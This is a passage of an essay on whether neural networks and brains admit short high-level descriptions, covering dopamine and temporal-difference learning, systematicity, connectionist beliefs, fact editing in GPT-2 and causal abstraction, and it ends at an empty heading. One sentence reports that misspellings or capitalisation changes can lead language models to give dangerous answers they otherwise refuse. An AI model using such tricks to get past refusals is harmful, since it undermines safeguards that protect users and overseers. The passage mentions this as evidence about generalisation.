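Neuroscientists have sometimes found an algorithm that fits the activity of real neurons. The best-known case concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared a learning algorithm with recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons responded to the cue and no longer to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

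The algorithm is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton, who later wrote "The Bitter Lesson", had developed for machines in the 1980s. It gives each situation a value V, its estimate of the reward still to come. At each step it calculates a prediction error

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation),

where r is the reward just received and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then raises V for the present situation by a small fraction of δ.

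If the reward is 1 and γ is set to 1 for simplicity, the juice at first produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, because every value is 0 before learning. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the cue rises to 0.1. On the next trial the error at the juice is 0.9, so the value rises to 0.19. After many trials the value of the cue is close to 1. The cue still arrives without warning and now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, while the juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These numbers match the burst at the cue, the lack of response to the juice, and the drop when the juice doesn't come.

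The theory also predicted the effect of an intervention. Rats that already expect sugar after one cue learn little about a second cue presented with it, because the sugar no longer surprises them. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons when the expected sugar arrived, which should act as an artificial surprise. The rats then learned about the second cue.

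Later work has complicated this account. A team from DeepMind and Harvard reported in 2020 that some dopamine neurons respond as if the expected reward were large and others as if it were small, so together they may represent a range of possible outcomes. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different theory, in which dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to find its likely cause. They gave mice sugar at random times and found that the dopamine response to it grew with experience, which they said the standard theory could not explain. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that a version of temporal-difference learning could explain their main evidence if it properly represented the waiting periods between rewards. Other dopamine neurons respond to movement. The formula therefore describes many experiments well, but probably not everything that dopamine does.

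This example also reveals less about trained networks than it may seem to. The formula describes how an animal learns, but it does not explain the result of that learning, including how the monkey's brain recognises the cue or stores its value. People already know the learning rule for artificial networks.

### What a fly's wiring diagram can predict

In 2024 a collaboration published a connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They estimated the strength of each connection from the number of contact points between the two neurons. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would help extend the fly's feeding tube. They confirmed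 many of these predictions by activating the neurons in living flies. The model left out hormones and many other influences, so it could not show how hunger changes the fly's behavior.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the known connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, then used gradient descent to set the unknown strengths of those connections so that the network could detect motion in videos. Its units behaved like the real cells in ways that agreed with 26 earlier studies. Knowing both the wiring and the task let the researchers predict what individual cells do.

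A simulation can get the right answers without providing a high-level description. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines understanding a circuit as having a summary that is both faithful and economical, which excludes a stored simulation of the whole circuit. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) puts the fly's wiring on a faster, brain-inspired chip, but the description is as long as before.

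One of the fly's circuits does have a short description. A ring of neurons works as a compass. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and the activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Theorists proposed such rings in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of direction. In 2017 researchers used light to activate a different patch in a fly, and the original patch went quiet, as the theory predicted. But genes lay out most of this circuit, so it is weaker evidence that circuits shaped by learning also have short descriptions.

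### What is missing between neurons and thoughts

Neuroscientists know a lot about single neurons and everyone knows a lot about people, but there is a large gap between these two levels of understanding. Nobody can say how your friend's brain stores the fact that her train is late, or how that fact changes her plan. MIRI compares the kind of account it wants with an explanation of a car's differential, the gears that let the wheels turn at different speeds. That explanation predicts very precisely how the gears will turn, and we can tell that it will fail if their teeth wear down and slip.

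The missing account may not always exist. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, Yarkoni discusses the default mode network, a group of brain regions that become more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. Researchers have linked it to memory, daydreaming and thoughts about oneself, but many still want to know its core function. Yarkoni doubts that it has one. The regions may appear together because of what people tend to think about at rest and how researchers measure brain activity.

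Yarkoni's other example is intelligence testing. People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others. Psychologists have looked for a single cause, but many unrelated skills could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 such skills and each test draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 of their 50 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A "general ability" will appear in the results even though nothing in the brain corresponds to it. The pattern is real in Dennett's sense and helps to predict scores, but researchers would have to study the separate skills to find its cause.

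### Could neuroscientists explain a microprocessor?

Neuroscientists cannot easily check their methods, because nobody knows what the correct results for a brain would be. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on the chip in an early Atari games console, which engineers already understand. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it exactly and record everything it did while it started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

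First they imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game could still draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped just one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference. No transistor is specific to a game, though a researcher might conclude from these results that some of the 186 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors". A transistor might, for example, help an adder carry a digit from one column to the next, and a game that needed no carrying before its first picture would start normally without it.

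Other methods produced results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, as some neurons do, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness. The average activity of whole areas showed rhythms like brain waves. A statistical test for whether one area influences another found some real connections but missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns followed the chip's clock and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory. None of these methods showed that the chip fetches an instruction, works out what it means, carries it out, and fetches the next, which is what engineering students learn about it.

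The chip has a short, accurate description, and these methods failed to find it even with complete data. So when similar methods fail to explain a brain, that is poor evidence that no explanation exists.

People designed the chip, so the experiment does not show that brains also have a short description. It also does not show that the methods are useless on brains, since doctors located the visual cortex partly by studying injuries that caused blindness. The chip is a hard case because the rules of each game are in a program on a cartridge, so studying the transistors alone could never explain why a player loses a life. Jonas and Kording accept that they used the methods naively. They suggest that the damage tests would have revealed more if the chip had repeated one simple operation, and that anyone who already knew about adders could have looked for an adder.

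### Do brains learn simple rules?

Hasson and colleagues doubt that the brain has simple rules for neuroscientists to find. They argue that brains and artificial networks use their huge numbers of connections to fit the data directly, without modelling the process that produced it. To illustrate this "direct fit", they trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a smooth curve that repeats forever. The points all lay between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. The network was accurate for new points within this range but failed outside it, even though the same formula applies there. Then they trained it over a wider range on an irregular curve with no simple formula, and it fitted that curve well too.

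They think the world is more like the irregular curve, and that an animal with enough varied experience rarely has to go beyond the range it has learned. They cite FaceNet, a network trained on 200 million pictures of about 8 million people, which can recognise people it has never seen. They expect that if it were trained only on Western faces, it would do badly on East Asian faces, as people often do with faces from groups they seldom meet. They also warn that experimenters who vary only one or two features of a picture may find only those features in the brain's response and mistake them for the brain's code.

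The argument weakens the case for simple rules inside the brain, but not for other high-level descriptions. Hasson and colleagues use only FaceNet's training pictures, not its weights, to predict how it would fail. Their first network can also be described briefly and accurately as computing the sine of x when x is between −5 and 5, and that description includes the range where it holds. The irregular curve and the random telephone numbers have no such short description.

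Their demonstration also doesn't show that every network works by filling in gaps between examples. As Gyges noted, a language model that adds reliably cannot have memorised every sum. People can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that current direct-fit models fall short on some high-level tasks.

### Do better predictions cost understanding?

Neuroscientists now use artificial networks as models of the brain, which raises the worry that they are replacing one mystery with another. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that they face a trade-off, since the models that predict neurons best are the hardest to understand. One example comes from devices that let a person move a cursor or a robotic arm by means of brain signals. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron in the area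 controlling movement has a favourite direction:

firing rate = baseline + strength × cos(intended direction − favourite direction).

A neuron that favours "up", with a baseline of 20 and a strength of 10, would fire at 30 for an upward movement, 20 for a sideways one and 10 for a downward one. The computer draws an arrow in each neuron's favourite direction, making the arrow longer the more the neuron fires above its baseline, and then adds the arrows together. This is accurate only if the favourite directions are spread evenly, which they are not. If too many neurons favour "up", the result tilts upwards. But people who use the device learn to compensate, and a scientist can see at once why the tilt occurs.

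Later devices use neural networks, which predict the movement more accurately but in a way nobody can easily follow. Chirimuuta's test of understanding is whether a scientist can foresee a model's typical consequences without exact calculations. A scientist could not do this for a neural network even with all its equations written out, because the equations would have too many interacting terms.

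Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model is different from understanding the thing it models. In their example, a system's behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model includes all five, each with a different weight, but she makes mistakes when using it and always forgets the fifth. She understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she understands the system better. Suppose the true weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and every factor is 10. The right answer is 27. Bob gets 20, and Alice gets 26 if she makes no other mistake. If the third factor rises to 20, the right answer becomes 34 and Alice gets 33, but Bob still gets 20 because his model leaves that factor out.

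Researchers have trained networks to remember items over a delay. In some of these networks, the connections changed briefly with use, as they do in the brain. Both kinds of network coped with distractions, but the ones with changing connections lost less of their ability when connections were removed, and their activity looked more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. Comparing the networks with the cortex gave researchers evidence about memory, even though they didn't have a full account of either.

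Crook and Kästner show that the trade-off is not inevitable. But Alice can keep four terms in her head and nobody can keep a million, so, as they accept, whether a particular complex model improves understanding has to be tested by experiment. Their distinction also helps less with AI, because explaining a language model requires understanding the network itself, whereas a neuroscientist can learn about the brain from a network that is only partly understood.

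### How far does the comparison with the brain hold?

People are good at predicting one another partly because they are built alike. To guess whether a joke about funerals will upset a friend, you can imagine hearing it in her place. This method may fail with an artificial network. Language models often respond as a person would because they learn from human writing, but GPT-4 was far better at counting letters when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, which someone who imagined doing the counting would not expect. People can also predict things less like themselves, such as dogs and chess programs, by working out what they are trying to achieve.

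In other ways networks are much easier to study. A neuroscientist can record only a tiny fraction of a person's 86 billion neurons, and the brain has already changed by the time an experiment is repeated. An AI researcher can read and change a network's weights, and can give the same input to a thousand identical copies of it. Researchers can therefore test an explanation much more thoroughly in a network than in a brain, but they still have to find the explanation. Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their chip and did not find the adders.

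## Is a neural network just the hardware for a higher-level program?

The games in Jonas and Kording's experiment could have run on a different chip, so an engineer who wanted to understand one of them could read its program and ignore the transistors. In the late 1980s philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about whether a neural network is likewise just the hardware for a program that does the thinking. If it is, the weights are one of many ways to run a program made of symbols and rules, and anyone who found the program could mostly ignore the weights. Some thought that any network able to think would have to run such a program. Others thought that rules could describe a network only roughly, or that nothing in a network might correspond to an individual belief.

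### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn based the best-known argument against connectionism on this observation in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They called the property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences, or to think some thoughts, comes with the ability to understand or think certain others.

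Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, because sentences have parts. If any name can go before or after the verb, someone who knows 100 names and 50 verbs can form 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 sentences, including the reverse of each one. Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same explanation to thoughts. The thought that John loves the girl must contain a part for John that also appears in the thought that the girl loves John.

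Nothing in the general design of a network requires such parts. A network might have one unit for "John as the lover" and an unrelated unit for "John as the loved one", and training could produce one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that even animals' minds work this way. They bet that an animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

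Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could think, because both sides accepted that people can build a symbol-processing machine out of a network's units. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for connectionists. Their theory of the mind is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and it is no alternative to symbols if it explains systematicity by having the network run a symbolic program. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, a systematic network should use the same internal symbol for John in every thought about him, and its operations should treat all names alike.

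Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument assumes connectionists avoid structured representations, although many had tried to build them. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later pointed out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "The girl loves John". Symbols make systematicity easy to achieve, but something else, such as evolution or training, has to favour it.

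### Rules that are nearly true

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs, an outcome he wrote would be a "genuine defeat" for many connectionists. He accepted that rules describe people well when they consciously follow instructions, as a beginner in physics does. But in skilled and intuitive thinking, he proposed, units stand for details too fine for words to name, and a concept such as "coffee" is a pattern over many units, each of which also takes part in many other patterns. On this account, the units follow exact laws, but a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

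Suppose a network forms past tenses by adding up pushes for and against "-ed". Every verb gets a push of 3 towards "-ed", and any resemblance to irregular verbs pushes the other way. That opposing push is 0.2 for "walk", 2.5 for "glow", which resembles "blow" and "grow", and 6 for "blow" itself. The rule "add -ed unless the verb is on the list of exceptions" describes the results well. But only the numbers explain why a little random noise will sometimes produce "glew" but leave "walked" unchanged. The bracket circuit described earlier is a real example. The rule "close a nested list with two brackets" roughly describes what that model does, and the average it takes over the text explains when it fails.

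Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that approximate meanings would undermine reasoning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower" means the same thing each time. If its meanings are merely similar, someone has to explain why the inference never fails.

In 1990 Smolensky published a scheme that gives a network structure without giving it separate symbols. Let John be the pair of numbers (1, 1) and the girl (1, −1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To put John in the role of lover, multiply each of his numbers by each number of the role, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1). The girl as loved one gives (1, −1, −1, 1). The network represents the whole thought by the sum of the two, so its four units take the values

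John loves the girl: (2, 0, 0, 2)

The girl loves John: (2, 0, 0, −2).

The average of the first two numbers and the average of the last two together identify who does the loving. They are (1, 1) for the upper line, which is John, and (1, −1) for the lower line, which is the girl. The same short procedure works for both lines, even though no unit stands for John or for the lover. A network that can represent either thought can also represent the other.

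Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the representation of John is not actually present in (2, 0, 0, 2), so it cannot cause the network's next step. A symbol in a computer's memory, they argued, is there whether or not anyone extracts it. This objection seems too strict, because if a later layer takes the average and acts on the result, the information about John does affect what happens next. An experimenter could confirm this by changing that information.

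### Have networks become systematic?

The best-known modern attempt to meet the challenge is a 2023 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. They invented a small language in which some words meant coloured circles and others meant operations. If "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles, anyone who learned that "zup" meant a yellow circle could work out that "zup fep" meant three yellow circles. People who studied 14 examples got about 80% of new instructions exactly right. Lake and Baroni then trained a network on a long series of such puzzles. They changed the meanings of the words each time, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to work them out from examples. It did about as well as people on new puzzles and made similar mistakes.

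The network still failed at kinds of generalisation it had not practised, such as handling sentences structurally more complex than any in its training. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that training had taught it a set of specific skills rather than a general ability to combine parts. But people also practise language for years, and nobody knows how systematic they would be without that practice.

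Language models later achieved much of this without puzzles designed for the purpose. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training text. Even for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. The review also lists failures. A misspelling or a change in capital letters can lead a model to give a dangerous answer that it would otherwise refuse, which suggests that its refusals depend more on particular wordings than on a general rule.

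Another failure resembles the one that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but often could not name her son. When such a fact is in the prompt, a model can usually answer in both directions, so it can represent both. It fails when it has to retrieve the fact from its weights. A symbolic program can have the same weakness. The telephone directory program quickly finds a number from a name, but it would have to search the whole list to find a name from a number.

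The main dispute of 2025 was about long chains of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, or 1,023 moves for ten. Researchers at Apple reported that the leading reasoning models of the time solved small puzzles but failed almost completely on large ones, even when the prompt contained the procedure. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move, which hit limits on answer length, and that they could write a short program to produce the moves. The critics also found that another of the study's tests included puzzles with no solution.

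Fodor and Pylyshyn had the same argument with earlier connectionists, with the sides reversed. Almost nobody can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and David Rumelhart and James McClelland took this as a sign that people don't apply the rules of grammar without limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people know the rule but run out of memory, since they do better with pencil and paper. By that standard, a model that fails from memory but succeeds when it can write and run a program has shown some grasp of the rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that adding memory to a network requires changing its wiring. This no longer holds in the same way, because a transformer can read a longer text with the same weights, up to a limit.

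### Does the program describe the task or the method?

Griffiths and colleagues infer from these results that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence of symbols in the mind. In 1988 only symbolic programs behaved systematically, so it was reasonable to think that people ran one, but now networks behave systematically too. They propose keeping symbolic systems as accounts, at Marr's computational level, of the problem that minds have to solve, and treating networks as accounts of how minds approximate the solution.

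The first neural network in Stockfish shows how this could work. It learned from the old hand-written formula's scores, so someone who knew the formula could predict most of the network's scores, even though the network need not have contained the formula's terms. Similarly, language models learn from text, computer code and mathematics, which people produce with the help of grammar and other rules. Griffiths and colleagues stress that networks have shown these abilities only after training on such material.

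The proposal explains why symbolic descriptions are useful even if a network contains no symbols, but it doesn't show that networks contain none. A network that learns to imitate a symbolic system might do so by building a version of it. According to the review, this is possible, but networks might also work so differently that theories of the mind should drop symbols, and the truth probably lies somewhere in between. As with translation, the quality of the answers can't show how a network produces them, so researchers have to look inside the network.

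In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues studied how a large open language model continues patterns such as "cat dog cat, sun pen sun, cup hat". The answer is "cup", whatever the words mean. They found that some early parts of the model marked each word as A or B, according to its place in the pattern. Later parts used the sequence of As and Bs to predict that an A came next, and parts near the end fetched the word marked A. When the researchers copied the marks from one prompt into another, the model's answer changed accordingly. These steps closely resemble a program with variables, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. In a 2026 survey, Keller and Eisenmann also conclude that symbolic representations have emerged in language models, although neither the architecture nor the training explicitly rewards them.

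A symbolic mechanism for a task as simple as copying a three-word pattern is weak evidence that a language model runs a symbolic program throughout. Griffiths and colleagues note that such mechanisms often break when someone rephrases the input slightly. A model might follow a small program in one task and weigh thousands of loose associations in another.

### Sixteen facts about dogs, cats and fish

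Systematicity concerns the parts of a thought, but there is a separate dispute about whole beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if a certain kind of network is a correct model of human memory, there may be no such things as beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether the model was correct.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. According to Ramsey and colleagues, in folk psychology, beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau might know that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler says he stayed at the hotel and came back on that train, and Clouseau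 concludes that he is lying. Under folk psychology, there is a true answer to whether Clouseau used the fact about the hotel, the fact about the train, or both.

To show what a memory without separate beliefs would look like, the three built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its inputs were sentences coded as strings of 16 bits. "Dogs" was 11000011, "fur" was 00001111, and the two together stood for "Dogs have fur". They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It then correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which it had been trained on.

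Network A has 68 weights and five biases, which are constants that units add to their weighted sums. Ramsey and colleagues found no part of these 73 numbers that stores "Dogs have fur." Many weights throughout the network help it judge that sentence, and each of them also helps it judge other sentences. They argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network used its belief about dogs' fur when it judged a sentence about cats.

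They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra fact, whereas a symbolic memory would simply have gained an entry. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would networks trained on 15 or 18 sentences, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing that the weights of all these networks had in common. They concluded that the things that believe dogs have fur are too unlike one another to form a natural category in a connectionist theory.

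The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on the same 16 sentences from different random weights would probably also have differed in many places. The experimenters could have isolated the effect of the extra fact by starting from the trained Network A and teaching it about fish eggs. The philosopher Andy Clark also objected that networks with different weights can have something in common at a higher level. In the 1980s Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained several copies of a network to pronounce written English, each from different starting weights. The trained weights differed, but the hidden units grouped similar sounds in much the same way.

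There may also be a high-level description of Network A that doesn't mention separate beliefs. All 16 answers, and the network's answers to the two new sentences, follow from one rule: the answer is yes when the sentence gives a mammal fur, paws, fleas or legs, or gives a fish scales, fins or gills, and otherwise no. This rule has the form of XOR with the outputs reversed, giving "yes" for a match, so no network without hidden units could learn it. Only experiments on the hidden units could show whether the network used the rule. If it did, it could be truly described in terms of kinds of animal, even though it would be false to say that it stored 16 beliefs.

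People may hold many beliefs in this way. You probably already believed that no trout has a driving licence, but your brain is unlikely to have stored that belief separately.

### What else could count as a belief?

Other critics suggested that a belief might be somewhere Ramsey and colleagues had not looked, such as in the pattern of activation across the hidden units. When Network A reads "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units are active at 21, 75, 73 and 12 percent, and each sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than these patterns do. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time, and it disappears with the next input.

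The critics then suggested that the belief is the network's lasting tendency to produce the pattern, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. This explains how a belief can last when the pattern does not, but it doesn't solve Clouseau's problem. All of Network A's tendencies depend on the same 73 numbers, so nobody can say that the tendency concerning the hotel was at work and the one concerning the train was not.

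*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* questions the step from networks to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist. Quantum physics doesn't support our belief in tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Whether networks rule out beliefs depends on which episode in the history of science the case resembles. Smolensky compared symbolic theories of the mind with classical mechanics, which physicists still use although quantum mechanics is more accurate. Ramsey and colleagues instead compared beliefs with caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Nothing in the later theory of moving molecules resembled the fluid, so scientists stopped believing in it. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that choosing between such comparisons is a judgment call. Beliefs, unlike caloric, are also still useful, because people successfully predict one another with them. In Dennett's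 terms, they could be real patterns without being separate parts of the brain.

A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can still delete just that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if networks turned out to store facts in some hidden way that similarly let someone delete one fact and leave the others alone, a possibility that experiments can now test.

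### Changing one fact in a language model

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to change single facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. To find where a fact was stored, they gave the model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to its representation of the name, so that it no longer produced "Seattle". They then restored the model's original activations one place at a time and noted which restorations brought "Seattle" back. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was the most effective.

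They treated one weight matrix there as a lookup table. The matrix takes a list of numbers representing a name (the key) and turns it into another list (the value), which carries facts about the thing named. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they worked out what value would make it output "Rome" and changed the matrix so that the tower's key produced that value. The edited model usually gave the new answer even when they rephrased the question.

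The arithmetic of the edit shows how separate the facts are. The method chooses a list of numbers, u, whose product with the tower's key (a weighted sum like the one inside a unit) is 1. For any other key, the edit has this effect:

change in its value = change in the tower's value × (u · key).

If u · key is 0 for the Louvre, the edit doesn't change the Louvre's value. If it is 0.3, the Louvre's value gets 30% of the change that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method therefore uses a u that keeps these products small for the keys the model is likely to use. Each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, so the products can be 0 for all the other keys only if those keys don't span all 6,400 dimensions. If the model has keys for far more than 6,400 names, they may span them all.

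Later tests found such side effects. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a smaller version of GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome. When they gave it the text "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in", the edited model continued with "Rome". Ordinary tests had missed this because their prompts did not include the Louvre before a question about something else. Other researchers made hundreds or thousands of edits in a row, and the models gradually lost other facts before suddenly breaking down. Some models broke after a single edit, but a later study traced this to an irregularity in the editing code, so these failures provide little evidence about how the models store facts.

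Edits also change too little. If an edit changes who someone's mother is, the answers about their grandparents and siblings should change too. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits for such consequences in 2023 and found that the leading methods usually missed them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Folk psychology allows for some inconsistency, since Henry may learn that his keys are in the refrigerator and still look for them in the bedroom. But if a person said that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome and kept giving directions to it through Paris, we would suspect that they had memorised a sentence without changing their mind.

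In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where the tracing method locates a fact, as they should if the method finds where the model stores it. They found almost no relation, and could often change a fact by editing a layer where the tracing had found little. A successful edit therefore shows that a change in one place can override an answer, but not that the original fact was stored there.

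By 2025 researchers had better editing methods. One of them, AlphaEdit, restricts each edit to directions that a large sample of other facts does not use. But that year Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that the usual tests had been too easy, because testers had fed the model the correct beginning of each answer while checking the rest. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, the success rate fell from about 96% to 38.5%.

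These results weaken the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, because researchers can often change one answer and leave most others alone, which seemed impossible for Network A. But they don't show that the models have the separate beliefs that folk psychology assumes, since editing a fact also changes some unrelated answers and fails to change many related ones. Language models also have a second kind of memory, the prompt, which the small networks lacked. Each sentence in the prompt is a separate record that anyone can remove without changing the rest.

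### What to look for inside a network

Suppose a language model has learned Clouseau's two facts in training and concludes that the butler is lying. An investigator could weaken whatever the model uses to represent "the hotel is closed" and rerun the model, then do the same for the fact about the train. If folk psychology is right about the model, the results should show whether the conclusion depended on one fact, the other, or either. If the model is like Network A, the investigator should be unable to target either fact without disturbing many unrelated answers.

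Fodor and Pylyshyn would predict that the model uses the same representation of the hotel to conclude that nobody can have breakfast there, and that an operation that works for hotels also works for any other closed building. Smolensky would expect the representation to shift a little from one use to the next. A rule such as "if the place is closed, nobody stayed there" would predict most of the model's answers but fail when opposing pressures were nearly equal, and we could identify those cases only by looking at the numbers.

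The same model could give different results for different tasks. Even for one task, the results might fall between the predictions, for example if changing the network's representation of the hotel had the expected effect in nine cases out of ten. The investigator would then have to decide how exact a match is needed to say that the network runs the program.

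## How can a high-level description of a network be tested?

The two XOR networks described at the start gave the same answers by different methods, so we cannot tell from a network's answers alone which program it runs. Suppose a network always correctly adds three whole numbers, a, b and c, each from 1 to 10. It might add a and b first, add b and c first, or look up the answer in a table of all 1,000 possible inputs.

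Researchers could look inside the network for a + b. They often train a small extra program, called a probe, to read some quantity from the activations. But if a layer holds a and b separately, a probe that outputs a + b may have done the addition itself. And even if the layer does hold a + b, the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

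### Swapping activations

Geiger and colleagues proposed changing the network's activations and checking whether the output changes as the high-level description predicts. In their example, the network that adds, the description is a model that computes an intermediate variable, s = a + b, and then outputs s + c. The researcher also has to propose where the network holds s, such as in a group of units in one layer.

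In an interchange intervention, the researcher first runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at the proposed place. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and lets the rest of the computation continue. In the model, s is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the network should output 12.

Other outputs would count against the description. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use this place, 9 that the place holds only a, and 15 that it already holds the whole sum. But an output of 12 doesn't prove that the place holds a + b. The swap would also give 12 if the place held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (10 + 2), because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping any two of them adds 6. Activations from (4, 6, 9) would distinguish these possibilities, because the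 predicted outputs would be 13 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 15 for a + c.

Researchers therefore make many swaps with varied inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that come out as predicted. The 1,000 inputs of the adding task give a million ordered pairs. A place that has no effect on the network's output would score 6.7%, because a + b is the same in both inputs for that share of the pairs. In a task with only two possible answers, such a place can score about 50%, so a score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance.

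Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, in which a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words like "every", "no" and "not", and a program based on rules of logic can solve the task. A network built on BERT, a language model from 2018, got 88% of the answers right, and one with an older design got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the steps of the logical program, but they revealed no such structure in the older design.

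### The formal definition

Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when every such test succeeds. Let N be the network, M the simple model, x an input and i a change to the network's activations. We also need a translation, τ, which turns states of the network into states of the model and changes to the network into changes to the model. M is a causal abstraction of N under τ if, for every input and every change,

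τ(N[i](x)) = M[τ(i)](τ(x)),

where N[i] is the network after change i. On the left, we change the network, let it run, and translate the result upward. On the right, we translate the change and the input upward first, and then run the changed model. In the adding example, the left side means overwriting the activations and reading 12 from the network's output. The right side means setting s to 9 in the model and adding 3. The two routes must lead to the same state of the model, including its intermediate variables.

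The definition allows M to be any algorithm, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, although for large networks researchers usually aim for an approximate match. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues express many existing methods in these terms, including the tracing method that Meng and colleagues used to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. Most of the later disputes are about which translations to allow, which the definition doesn't specify.

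### Finding the right directions

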